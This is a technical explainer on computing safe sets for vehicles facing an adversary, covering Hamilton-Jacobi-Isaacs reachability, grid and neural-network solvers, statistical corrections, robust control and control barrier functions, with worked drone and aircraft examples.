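With no time limit, the value function while the vehicles are closing is V = r − v²/(2(30 − B)), the gap minus the distance needed. It satisfies the equation. The expression l − V equals v²/(2(30 − B)), which is positive, so the other expression has to be zero. Since V does not depend on time, ∂V/∂t = 0. The gradient has the components 1 and −v/(30 − B), and hence

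∇V·f = −v + v(u − d)/(30 − B).

The maximum over u is at u = 30 and the minimum over d is at d = B, which gives −v + v = 0, as required.

The table also shows that a guarantee becomes very sensitive to errors in the envelope when the opponent's ability is close to the defender's. If the engineer assumes B = 20 and the true value is 21, the distance she calculated is 56 m too short, but if she assumes 28 and the true value is 29, it is 2,500 m too short.

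But the 5,000 m figure is misleading, because it requires both sides to accelerate as hard as they can for 100 s. In that time the opponent would gain 2,900 m/s and our vehicle would change its velocity by 3,000 m/s, which no drone could do. If the opponent can gain at most 50 m/s in total, the distance needed at B = 29 falls to about 332 m. Even if he could gain those 50 m/s instantly, 375 m would be enough. A well-founded limit on his top speed is therefore more useful here than a limit on his acceleration. However, the state then has to include how much speed he has already gained, and each extra variable increases the amount of computation.

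### Who knows what

The order "max over u of min over d" means the opponent picks d after seeing u, but without knowing the defender's later choices. A rule for picking d this way is called a non-anticipative strategy.

Mitchell and colleagues chose a non-anticipative opponent, who knows everything that an opponent reacting to the state would know, plus the defender's current control, so the computed safe set can be too small but never too large. They also considered several alternatives. If both sides fixed their whole plans in advance, the analysis would not describe controllers that react. An opponent who knew the defender's entire future plan would know more than any real enemy could. Letting each side react only to the current state would describe real controllers best, but it does not lead so easily to an equation of this kind.

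The opponent often gains nothing from the additional knowledge. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, calls a system separable if its motion is the sum of a part that depends on u and a part that depends on d. In such a system, max-min and min-max give the same result, so it makes no difference who chooses first. The two vehicles in a line are an example, because full braking is our best choice whatever the opponent is doing. The *FAQs* of the CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, state that the best control for separable systems is the same as if each side reacted only to the state. Two aircraft that each control only their own flight are usually separable, so giving the opponent the additional knowledge does not make the analysis more conservative.

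The order in which the two sides choose matters when the effect of one side's choice depends on the other's. Suppose a drone can send on either of two radio channels and an enemy can jam one of them. If the enemy sees which channel the drone is using, he always jams it, and if he has to choose first, the drone always gets through. A real jammer takes some time to find the channel, so the drone gets through some of the time, but the standard analysis assumes the jammer finds it instantly.

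Mitchell and colleagues mention another source of pessimism. Engineers often treat an unknown constant, such as the mass of a drone's payload, as part of d. The analysis then allows the mass to change from one moment to the next, although it is actually fixed.

### Two aircraft

The example that Mitchell and colleagues used to check their method has two aircraft flying at the same height. One, the pursuer, tries to get within a set distance of the other, the evader. Each flies at a constant speed and can only choose how fast to turn. Two positions and two headings make six variables, but only the relative position and heading matter, so three are enough. With the evader at the origin and facing along the x₁ axis, the motion is

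dx₁/dt = −s + s cos x₃ + u x₂,

dx₂/dt = s sin x₃ − u x₁,

dx₃/dt = d − u.

Here x₁ and x₂ give the pursuer's position, x₃ is its heading relative to the evader's, s is the speed of both aircraft, and u and d are the turn rates of the evader and the pursuer. If both turn rates lie between −1 and 1 and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the components of ∇V, then the max-min part of the equation becomes

p₁(−s + s cos x₃) + p₂ s sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|.

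The absolute values appear because each pilot does best by turning as hard as possible to one side. The evader's direction depends on the sign of p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃, and the pursuer's on the sign of p₃. A computer can therefore find both controls at any state with a few multiplications.

Mitchell's companion report gives the speed as 5, the capture distance as 5 and the maximum turn rate as 1, all without units. The unsafe region stopped growing after about 2.6 time units, which is about 98 s if distance is in nautical miles and the aircraft fly at 480 knots. Under these assumptions, a pursuer who cannot force the separation below 5 nautical miles within 98 s can never do so.

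This game has an exact solution, so Mitchell and colleagues could measure their program's error at about 240,000 points on the true boundary of the unsafe region. The average error was less than 3% of the spacing between grid points, and the largest was about one spacing. On the finest grid in the companion report, the largest error was 0.21 units, or about 380 m if one unit is a nautical mile.

The program is designed to be accurate rather than cautious, so it may label some unsafe states near the boundary as safe. Its result is therefore not strictly sound. An engineer can add a buffer by requiring V to exceed the largest likely error, but she usually has no exact solution to measure that error against. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2005 that methods based on viability theory, a related branch of mathematics, could guarantee that errors fall in a chosen direction, but would locate the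 boundary less precisely.

They also tested the approach on about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, treating each aircraft in turn as the pursuer of the other. It detected all the potential conflicts and raised three false alarms. This is good evidence that the simple model fits airliners at cruising height, but weaker evidence that it fits combat aircraft, which change speed and height much more.

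The controller resolved one of the conflicts by ordering an aircraft to descend, a manoeuvre that a model of horizontal motion does not include. Omitting one of the defender's options only makes the computed safe set smaller than it could be, but omitting one of the opponent's can make it too large. A model for weapons therefore has to be most complete about the enemy's aircraft, although that is the part the engineer knows least about.

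### Forward reachable sets

Another approach takes less computation and works forwards from the present. The forward reachable set of a vehicle contains every state it could be in at a given later time. To check a planned path, the engineer computes this set for the opponent and confirms that it never overlaps the path. She does not have to solve a game, because the calculation ignores how her own vehicle would react later.

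That omission can make the forward check too restrictive. Suppose our drone flies at 25 m/s and must stay at least 50 m from an opponent who is 500 m away and flies at up to 20 m/s. Both can turn instantly, and the drone plans to hover for a minute. The opponent could come within 50 m after 22.5 s, so the plan fails the forward check. But the drone is faster and could fly directly away whenever the opponent came close, so the backward computation classifies every starting distance above 50 m as safe. Replanning every few seconds makes the forward check less restrictive, provided that each new plan includes a safe way out.

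Forward sets take less computation because the engineer can compute them for each vehicle separately. Sun, Tsiotras and colleagues, in *Pursuit-Evasion Games in Dynamic Flow Fields via Reachability Set Analysis*, used them for pursuit in winds and ocean currents that vary from place to place. Because the flow varies, describing the game takes both vehicles' positions rather than just their relative position, which means four variables in a plane. At 100 grid points per variable, a joint grid has 100 million points, while a separate grid for each vehicle has 10,000. When the pursuer is at least as fast as the evader, Sun and colleagues take capture to occur as soon as the pursuer's forward set covers the evader's.

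For the interceptor at the site, this calculation takes one line. At t seconds after detection, the interceptor can have reached any point within 60(t − 20) m of the centre, while the attacker can be anywhere within 45t m of a point 3,000 m from the centre. The interceptor's circle covers the attacker's when

60(t − 20) = 3,000 + 45t,

which gives t = 280 s. An attacker who flees in a straight line is caught at that time, 15.6 km from the site. This does not settle whether the defence works, because an attacker heading for the site needs only 44 s to reach the 1,000 m circle.

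The proof by Sun and colleagues also has a gap. It shows that wherever the evader chooses to be at the time of capture, some path would take the pursuer there. But the pursuer doesn't know that choice in advance, so it needs one rule that works for every choice. Without wind, flying straight at the evader is such a rule, so the figure of 280 s is correct. In a complicated current, showing that the pursuer's forward set covers the evader's does not prove that such a rule exists. Forward sets are therefore conservative for avoiding an opponent but can be too optimistic for catching one.

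### Solving the equation on a grid

Few problems have a solution that fits on one line, so a computer usually solves the equation at a finite number of points.

1. The program divides the range of each variable into M points, which makes Mⁿ grid points for n variables, and sets V equal to l at all of them.
2. At each point, it estimates ∇V from the values at neighbouring points.
3. It finds the best u and d and computes ∇V·f.
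4. It moves back in time by a small step Δt by adding Δt times ∇V·f to V. If the result is larger than the old value, it keeps the old value, so that a collision is never forgotten.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until V stops changing or the calculation has covered the whole period.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The table assumes 100 points per variable and 4 bytes per point.

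| Variables | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two vehicles in a line | 10,000 | 40 kB |
| 3 | Two aircraft at constant speed and equal height | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | Two drones in a wind that varies from place to place | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | Two aircraft at equal height that can change speed | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | The same aircraft with a difference in height | 1 trillion | 4 TB |
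| 8 | Two aircraft in three dimensions, each with its own heading, climb angle and speed | 10¹⁶ | 40 million GB |

A finer grid also needs smaller time steps, because the calculation becomes unstable if information has to travel too many grid points in one step. Halving the spacing in a three-variable problem therefore requires eight times as many points and twice as many steps, or 16 times the work.

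In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could examine problems with up to three variables interactively, and found four or five slow but feasible. Computers have since become much faster, but *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* still puts the limit at about six variables on standard hardware, and a problem of that size usually requires a coarse grid. A six-variable grid with 30 points per variable needs about 3 GB, but if it covers an area 6 km wide, its points are about 200 m apart. If the largest error is again about one spacing, the boundary of the safe set could be wrong by 200 m.

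Faster hardware has helped much more with small problems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved the two-aircraft problem in about 9 ms on a workstation graphics processor. A computer small enough to fit on a robot solved it 66 times a second on a grid with 41 points per variable. In a pursuit problem with four variables, going from 31 to 51 points per variable made the grid about seven times as large and increased the solution time about 14-fold, from 16 ms to 0.22 s.

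At these speeds a vehicle can recompute its safe set during an encounter, for example when the wind changes or the opponent proves more capable than expected. Earlier systems usually computed the set once, over minutes or hours, and then looked up the stored result. However, recomputing cannot restore the safety guarantee if the vehicle has used the wrong envelope for too long. If the two vehicles in a line are 600 m apart and closing at 100 m/s, our vehicle is safe under the assumption B = 20. If B is actually 25, it needs 1,000 m, and no control can guarantee that it avoids a collision.

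These solvers can easily handle the simplified defence of the site. Both drones can turn instantly, and the site looks the same from every direction, so three variables are enough: each drone's distance from the centre and the angle between them. If the drones have momentum and need time to turn, each one's velocity adds two variables, for a total of seven.

Bozdag, Honarpisheh and Sznaier (2025), in *Safe Control for Pursuit-Evasion with Density Functions*, avoid the grid by searching for a polynomial that proves an evader can reach its target without being caught. The method requires polynomial equations of motion, and the proof covers almost every starting state in the chosen set. If the search finds no polynomial, a safe strategy might still exist. Other researchers keep the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation and train neural networks to approximate V, which makes larger problems feasible,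 but the size of the error must still be established. A second attacker or interceptor adds its own position and velocity to the state, so even a small group of realistic drones has far too many variables for a grid.

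## Approximating safe sets that are too large to compute exactly

A realistic model of a small drone has about ten state variables. A game between two such drones has 20, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10⁴⁰ points. To avoid the grid, an engineer can split the problem into smaller ones, solve a linear version of it one state at a time, or train a neural network to approximate the value function. Some of these methods preserve more of the guarantee than others.

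### Splitting the system

If a six-variable system splits into two independent three-variable systems, the grid shrinks from a trillion points to two million. The answer can be exact if the parts are independent, but two mistakes make it unsound.

Splitting a safe-set calculation into parts can be unsound if each part assumes full use of the same equipment. Suppose a drone can accelerate at 10 m/s² in any horizontal direction and is flying into the corner of a walled yard. It needs 8 m/s² to stop before the north wall and 8 m/s² to stop before the east wall. It is safe from each wall when the two are analyzed separately, but stopping before both takes √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 m/s². The engineer can restore soundness by reserving 7 m/s² for each direction, but the result is more conservative.

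The other mistake is to analyse each danger separately and call a state safe if it is safe from each one. A drone in a narrow corridor can flee from an opponent at either end, but not from opponents at both ends. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that combining the answers this way can overstate safety and never understates it. In their tests on a simulated car, the method labelled some unsafe states as safe in every layout with several obstacles, and 1.3% of the drives in layouts with dead ends resulted in a collision. The solutions for each single obstacle were already accurate, so improving them would not have helped.

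### The Hopf formula and linear envelopes

For some linear systems, the Hopf formula gives the value at one state without computing it anywhere else. In coordinates z whose rate of change depends only on the two sides' controls, it reads

V(z, t) = max over p of [ p·z − J\*(p) + (T − t)H(p) ].

J is the margin at the final time T and must be convex. J\*(p) is the largest value of p·z − J(z) over all z, and H(p) is the max-min expression from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, with p in place of the gradient. The vector p has one entry for each of the n state variables, so the computer searches over n numbers instead of filling a grid with Mⁿ points.

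Suppose our drone flies at 20 m/s, the opponent flies at 25 m/s, and both can turn instantly. Failure means the two are within 50 m of each other. If z is their relative position, then J(z) = |z| − 50 and H(p) = (20 − 25)|p|, while J\*(p) is 50 when |p| is at most 1 and infinite otherwise. With the opponent 200 m away and 10 s left, the best p has length 1 and points along z, which gives V = 200 − 50 − 50 = 100 m.

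This value applies only to the final moment. Repeating the calculation for every earlier moment does not fully rule out a closer approach before then, because the defender may need a different manoeuvre for each moment.

Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024) report in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that earlier researchers had used the formula on linear systems with up to 4,096 variables. Their paper extends the formula to nonlinear systems without losing the guarantee. It replaces the true motion with a linear model, bounds the difference between the two, and treats that difference as the action of an imaginary extra opponent. If the controller can beat the real and imaginary opponents together, it can also beat the real one in the true system.

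For example, a drone flying at 60 m/s with heading θ moves sideways at 60 sin θ m/s, which a linear model might approximate as 60θ. For headings within 0.5 radians (29°) of zero, the error is at most 1.2 m/s, so the imaginary opponent can push the drone sideways at up to that speed. Widening the range to 1 radian raises the limit to 9.5 m/s. The error bound must hold in every state the vehicles might reach, so more manoeuvrable aircraft and longer encounters make the opponent stronger.

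Sharpless and colleagues applied the method to a pursuit game with five vehicles and 15 variables. In a follow-up, *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024), they acknowledge that these envelopes tend to be too conservative over long periods or for strongly nonlinear systems. They add artificial variables so a linear model fits more closely, but demonstrate this only on small systems.

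Random sampling can also replace the grid. *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) turns the equation into a series of simpler heat equations and estimates the solution at each state by averaging over random points. The method was applied to a 45-variable pursuit game between rockets. In smaller games that a grid could also solve, its relative error was between 3% and 20%. The repeated calculation converged almost perfectly in the 45-variable game, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it does not generally converge to the true solution.

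### Training a network to satisfy the equation

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to estimate V from a state and a time. The training program picks random states and times, measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation, so it needs no solved examples. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about half a million parameters, compared with a trillion points for a six-variable grid.

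Networks trained on the equation alone are often inaccurate, so DeepReach's successors also train on other information. *MADR* uses simulated encounters. From each starting state, the program tries many control sequences for one side while the other side follows the current network, and keeps the best outcome for the side it is varying. It then swaps the roles and trains the network to match both sets of outcomes.

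*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* avoids using the value function's gradient, ∇V, which neural networks represent poorly near creases in V. The method tries each control at its maximum and minimum and checks which leads to the better next state. It works backwards in time in short blocks, freezing the network for each block before training the next.

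*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also works backwards in time. At each step it uses an update that is a contraction, meaning that each repetition shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed factor. If the factor is one half, ten exact repetitions reduce the error about a thousandfold. A neural network only approximates each update, so some error remains.

The table gives one or two results from each method. ISAACS uses reinforcement learning to train a controller and its opponent together. The network in two of the tests is a mathematical problem with a known solution.

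| Source | Test and number of variables | Opponent | Result | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MADR* | Two ground robots, 6 | Pursuer | 7.82% of the region labelled unsafe (grid solution: 7.51%) | DeepReach 4.60%, ISAACS 0.37% |
| *MADR* | Quadcopter avoiding a pillar, 13 | Wind | 98.9% of runs safe | ISAACS 86.6% |
| *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* | Network, 80 | None | 2.1% of bad states labelled good | DeepReach with simulated runs 2.1%, reinforcement learning 25.6% |
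| Lee and colleagues | Network, 40 | None | 3.0% of states labelled safe were not | DeepReach 6.6%, with simulated runs 0.25% |
| Jang and Xiao | Quadcopter among obstacles, 10 | None | 0.004% to 0.16% of runs collided | DeepReach 0.10% to 13.2% |

The tests with the most variables had no opponent, so they are weak evidence about combat. *MADR* includes a 20-variable game between two drones, but no exact solution exists to check its result against.

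In the six-variable game, DeepReach labelled 4.60% of the region unsafe, but 7.51% was actually unsafe, so it missed at least 39% of the unsafe states. ISAACS missed at least 95% of them.

Average error rates can also hide large local errors. In the 40-variable test, DeepReach with simulated runs had the lowest rate of false safety. But when Lee and colleagues examined 100 two-dimensional slices of the state space, its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72 of them, compared with 27 for Contract2Reach. Such slices take up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so errors in them hardly affect an average, but an enemy who found one of these errors could exploit it every time.

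### Errors in the unsafe direction

A grid solution and a neural network both contain errors, but networks have a particular weakness at creases. Suppose wind carries a drone towards a long wall at 1 m/s, and the drone can move only parallel to the wall, at up to 1 m/s. If it is y metres from the wall and τ seconds remain, its worst margin is y − τ. Let x be its position along the wall. The function

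W = y − min(τ, |x|)

also satisfies the equation everywhere except on its creases, at x = 0 and |x| = τ. With 3 m to the wall and 5 s left, the true margin is −2 m, but at x = 0 the function W gives 3 m, as if that point were a refuge. A program that checks the equation at random states almost never lands on a crease. A smooth network has to round the crease off, but the violation is then confined to a narrow strip and adds little to the average error.

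Jang and Xiao prove that without an opponent, this kind of error can only overstate safety, because a function that starts from the correct final margin and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below the true value. Their proof does not cover games with an opponent, where the error could overstate or understate safety.

Their remedy is to train for two inequalities instead of the equation:

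W ≤ l, and max over u of ∇W·f(x, u) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0.

If a smooth function W satisfies both inequalities everywhere, some control always keeps W from falling as the vehicle moves and time runs out. The margin l is never less than W, so it stays non-negative whenever W does. W can therefore understate safety but never overstate it. The network's structure enforces the first inequality, apart from a small smoothing error. The training program searches for the worst violations of the second and corrects them, while enlarging the set of states that the network labels safe.

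In nine obstacle layouts for the simulated car, the trained network labelled no unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the checking grid, and it correctly identified 96.7% to 99.9% of the safe states. It made errors in more crowded layouts. Jang and Xiao do not claim that the result is formally sound, because training encourages the second inequality to hold but does not guarantee it.

### Opponents that are too weak

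When a program trains both sides of a game, the simulated opponent may also be weaker than the true worst case. *MADR* tests this directly in the six-variable game by starting 100 encounters from states that the grid solution labelled safe for the evader, all close to the boundary.

| How the evader was trained | Captures by a pursuer trained the same way | Captures by the pursuer from the grid solution |
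|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 45 | 71 |
| ISAACS | 32 | 60 |
| MADR | 17 | 17 |

An engineer who tested the ISAACS evader only against its own training partner would have underestimated its captures by almost half. The MADR evader did equally well against both pursuers, but the DeepReach pursuer caught it only once. In games too large for a grid, the engineer has no exact pursuer to reveal such a gap.

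### Statistical repairs

Engineers can correct a learned safe set by testing it on random samples. One technique, scenario optimisation, chooses a correction that works for every case in a sample and then bounds how often it will fail in new cases. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the formula

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where N is the number of random cases, ε the acceptable failure rate, 1 − β the confidence and d the number of quantities being adjusted. For a 10% failure rate, 99.9% confidence and one adjusted quantity, the formula gives 20 × (6.91 + 1), or about 158 cases. A 1% failure rate takes about 1,580 cases and a 0.1% rate about 15,800. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, which makes the technique attractive for large systems.

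Smith and colleagues apply it in two stages to a drone race with 12 variables. Before the race, they simulate pairs of nearby starting states to measure how far the drones' paths drift apart, then reduce the learned values to allow for this drift, which gives a cautious safe set. During the race, if the drone is outside this set, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates 158 starting states inside it. If any of them fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and tries again. When the drone is in neither the set nor the ball, a planning program takes over and steers it back.

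This hierarchical method won more simulated races than the alternatives, but the opponent always followed the same simple controller. The calculations took an average of 126 ms per step, longer than the 100 ms that each step of the race lasted. Smith and colleagues state that the 10% limit applies to the states they sampled, not to the states a drone meets while racing.

Sampling can also detect a bad network. For a quadcopter flying through a gate, the gradient-free method labelled 3.73% of all states safe, a small share mainly because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states. A sampling test then certified 3.65% of all states as having a failure rate of at most 1%. The same test certified no part of the safe sets learned by the two competing methods.

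Conformal prediction instead uses the network's errors on test states to set a buffer. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) compares the learned value at each test state with the margin that the controller achieves in simulation. The error is the amount by which the network overestimated the margin, or zero if it underestimated it. With 999 test states and a target of 99%, the buffer is the 990th smallest error. If that is 12 m, the controller treats a state as safe only if its learned margin exceeds 12 m.

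The 99% is an average over possible sets of test states. For any one set of 999, the true figure will usually lie between about 98.4% and 99.6%. The method also requires new states to be exchangeable with the test states, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Adding the buffer changes when the controller intervenes, and therefore which states it reaches, so Tabbara and colleagues test the complete controller a second time, on whole trajectories. An enemy who deliberately chooses unusual states would still violate the exchangeability requirement.

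The *MADR* experiment shows how much weaker a repaired claim can be than the original guarantee. Suppose an engineer can test against only the DeepReach pursuer and treats the 100 starting states as random draws. The pursuer catches the MADR evader once. She can then conclude, with 95% confidence, that it would catch the evader from fewer than 4.7% of such states, because at any higher rate one capture or none would happen less than 5% of the time. Her calculation is correct, but the pursuer from the grid solution caught the evader 17 times from the same states. The bound applies to randomly drawn states and one simulated opponent, whereas the original guarantee covered every state in the safe set and every opponent in the envelope.

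### Checking a network for every input

Neural-network verification aims to replace these probabilities with a proof. To verify a learned safe set, the engineer has to show that at every state on its boundary, some control keeps the system inside the set, whatever the opponent does. This condition concerns one fixed function, but verifying a neural controller requires following the whole loop, in which the controller acts, the opponent acts, the vehicles move and the controller acts again.

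A correct safe set does not guarantee a correct controller. In another test of the gradient-free method, with two cars passing through a bottleneck, the controller failed from 286 of 100,000 starting states that were all safe by construction. In the *MADR* experiment, even an evader steered by the grid solution was caught from 10 of the 100 safe starting states, where a small numerical or timing error was enough to lose.

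Verification software typically takes a box of possible inputs and calculates bounds on the network's output. For example, a tiny network might compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. For x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting the box at x = 0 gives the right bounds because one of the terms is always zero on each half.

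In a control loop, the overestimate from one step enlarges the input box for the next. If each step makes the box an extra 5% too wide, it is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. Splitting the boxes more finely reduces the error, but dividing every variable into ten parts produces a million boxes for six variables and 10²⁰ for 20. Good software splits only where necessary, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is the problem that ruled out the grid. Jang and Xiao leave a formal proof of their second inequality to future work, even though their system has no opponent.

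## Treating the opponent as a bounded disturbance: robust control

A game between two realistic drones has about 20 state variables, and half of them describe the opponent. Robust control drops most of the opponent's variables. The engineer models only the opponent's effect on her own system, as a disturbance d, and assumes that |d| ≤ D. Her controller has to work against every disturbance within that bound, whether a gust or an enemy causes it. For a drone that must stay a certain distance from another, she could use their relative position as the state and treat the other drone's velocity as d, with D = 45 m/s.

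This replacement is sound if the opponent can affect the system only through d and can never make d larger than D. But it lets the modeled opponent do things that a real one cannot.

A bounded disturbance can take any value within its bound at any moment, whatever its value was just before. A drone's velocity cannot change this way. A drone flying at 45 m/s that can accelerate at 20 m/s² needs 4.5 s to reverse its velocity, and by then it is back where it started. If its velocity is modelled as a disturbance, it can reverse at once, which would put the drone about 200 m further back after the same 4.5 s.

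A disturbance can also stay at full strength indefinitely, because a limit on the size of d cannot express a cap on the opponent's total change of speed. Such a cap greatly shortened the distance needed when two vehicles were closing in a line.

Finally, treating the opponent as a disturbance ignores his aims and assumes he does whatever is worst for the property the engineer specified. If she asks only how long the interceptor at the site needs to catch an attacker, the worst case is an attacker who flees, even though he is no danger to the site.

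All this makes the analysis more conservative, so it helps to leave as little as possible to the disturbance. Selvakumar and Bakolas's *Robust Time-Optimal Guidance in a Partially Uncertain Time-Varying Flow-Field* considers a vehicle steering to a fixed point through wind or currents. It splits the flow into a known part and an unknown part of limited size, and lets an imaginary evader in a pursuit game control only the unknown part. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 20 m/s has to fly 1 km with a tailwind of 12 m/s, give or take 3 m/s. It is sure to arrive within 35 s. If the engineer treats the whole wind as hostile, she has to allow for a headwind of 15 m/s and can guarantee arrival only within 200 s.

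### Sets that a controller can hold

A set K is robust invariant if

for every x in K there is a control u such that f(x, u, d) is in K for every |d| ≤ D,

where f gives the state one step later. In words, wherever the system is in K, the controller has a move that keeps it there whatever the disturbance does. The largest such set inside the permitted region is the safe set for an encounter with no time limit. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that K stays invariant if the controls become stronger or the disturbances weaker.

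A system with one variable shows how such a set depends on the opponent's strength:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ W.

Here x might be a drone's sideways error, and x⁺ is the error one step later. If neither the controller nor the opponent acts, the error grows by 20% per step. The controller measures x and sets u without access to the value of w.

Suppose the controller has to keep |x| ≤ r. At the upper end of the interval it pushes down as hard as it can while the opponent pushes up, so it needs 1.2r − 1 + W ≤ r, or

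r ≤ 5(1 − W).

The half-width r must also be at least W, because whatever u the controller picks, the next state can land anywhere in a band of width 2W, and the whole band has to fit inside the interval. When r is between these two limits, a suitable u always exists.

| Opponent's limit W | Smallest half-width the controller can hold | Largest half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
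| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Above 5/6 | None | None |

The two limits meet at W = 5/6. Above that value no interval can meet both, because its half-width would have to be at least W and at most 5(1 − W). Moving the interval away from zero does not help, because its ends obey the same limits. The guarantee therefore ends abruptly, since the controller can still keep the error between −0.83 and 0.83 at W = 5/6 but cannot guarantee any interval at higher values. An opponent with W = 0.9 who knows the controller's rule can drive the error from 0 to beyond 4 in 13 steps.

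Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive limits of this kind for linear systems with any number of variables. They show that in an unstable system like this one, an attacker can win with less than W = 1, the strength needed to cancel every control. The threshold is the control limit divided by the growth factor, 1/1.2 = 5/6. Enlarging the permitted region raises the threshold only in a stable system. For example, if the growth factor were 0.8 and the permitted region were |x| ≤ 10, the controller could cope with any W up to 3, three times the control limit.

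The sudden end comes from the controller's one-step delay. If the controller could measure w before setting u, it could hold some interval for every W below 1, and the largest such interval would shrink smoothly to zero as W approached 1. Acting twice as often shortens the delay, which lowers the growth per step to √1.2, or about 1.095, and raises the threshold from 83% to 91% of the controller's strength.

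For larger systems, a program can start with the permitted region and repeatedly remove the states from which the controller cannot guarantee staying in what remains at the next step. Stopping early is unsafe. With W = 0.5 and a permitted region of |x| ≤ 10, ten rounds leave a half-width of 3.7, but the largest set the controller can guarantee never to leave has a half-width of 2.5. From 3.7, the controller can guarantee only ten steps inside the permitted region. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) notes that these intermediate sets are generally not invariant and gives a method that approximates the largest invariant set from the inside.

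### Limiting energy instead of size

H-infinity control limits the opponent's total effort. It measures a signal by its energy, the square of its size added up over time, and looks for a controller that satisfies

∫|z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫|d|² dt.

Here z is the error the engineer wants to keep small, γ is the gain, and the system starts from zero. A disturbance with limited energy can then cause only an error with limited energy. For a linear system whose 20 variables the controller can measure, the standard calculation solves a matrix equation with 210 unknowns, so it can handle systems far too large to compute on a grid.

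In the one-variable example, the rule u = −0.7x gives x⁺ = 0.5x + w, which has a gain of 2, so the sum of the squared errors is at most four times the sum of the squared disturbances. Suppose the opponent's total energy is 1.44. Even if he used it all on one push of 1.2, far above the threshold of 5/6, the error would never exceed 1.39. Pushing at 0.2 on every step would use up the same energy in 36 steps, but a controller that can hold |x| ≤ 4 against W = 0.2 can do so forever. An energy limit therefore suits an opponent with a small battery or a few shots, while a size limit suits one who can keep pushing.

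The H-infinity inequality limits the total error, not the error at the worst moment, so it does not by itself protect a keep-out circle. In the example, it would allow an error of 2.4 on a single step, and the rule would then call for a control of 1.68, above the limit of 1. The tighter error bound of 1.39 comes from a separate calculation of the peak.

The small-gain condition extends this reasoning to a disturbance that reacts to the system. If the system turns disturbances into errors with gain γ₁, and the surroundings turn errors back into disturbances with gain γ₂, the loop is stable whenever

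γ₁γ₂ < 1.

With γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 0.4, the product is 0.8, and the loop amplifies any further disturbance by at most 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. At γ₂ = 0.5, the product is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. An opponent who always pushes with half the current error gives x⁺ = x, so the error never shrinks.

The opponent here may have a memory and react with a delay, because the gain applies to the whole history of the signals. But the condition assumes that he pushes little when the error is small, and an enemy has no reason to limit himself this way. The condition is much better suited to mistakes in the engineer's own model, such as a wing that produces 10% less lift than she calculated.

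### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h(x) that is positive inside the set to be held, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a system that moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u plus a disturbance, it has to satisfy

max over u of ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) − σ(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The term σ(x) is the fastest rate at which any allowed disturbance can reduce h. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h; a common choice is a constant times h. The inequality means that some control can always keep h from falling faster than α(h), a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge of the set. In *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) subtract one such term for the worst pursuer and another for noise. They prove that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the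 inequality keeps the system in the set.

For example, a drone that flies at up to 25 m/s must stay at least 50 m from an opponent that flies at up to 20 m/s. If h is the distance minus 50 m and α(h) = 0.1h, the drone must move away from the opponent at 20 − 0.1h m/s or more. At a distance of 450 m it may approach at up to 20 m/s, at 250 m it may no longer approach, and at 50 m it must retreat at 20 m/s or more, which is within its top speed. A safety filter uses this inequality to correct another controller, choosing the permitted control closest to the one requested.

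This takes far less computation than solving a game, but the engineer has to find h herself. If there is a state where no control satisfies the inequality, her h is not a barrier function, though another function might be.

If the real disturbance is larger than planned, a barrier function can still give some protection. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops a weaker guarantee, that small disturbances leave the state near the safe set. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) expresses it as h(x) ≥ −e(|d|), where e grows with the disturbance d. If the opponent in the earlier example flies at 22 m/s instead of 20, the distance can shrink to 30 m but no further. This bound holds only while the drone can outrun the opponent, which can catch it at speeds above 25 m/s.

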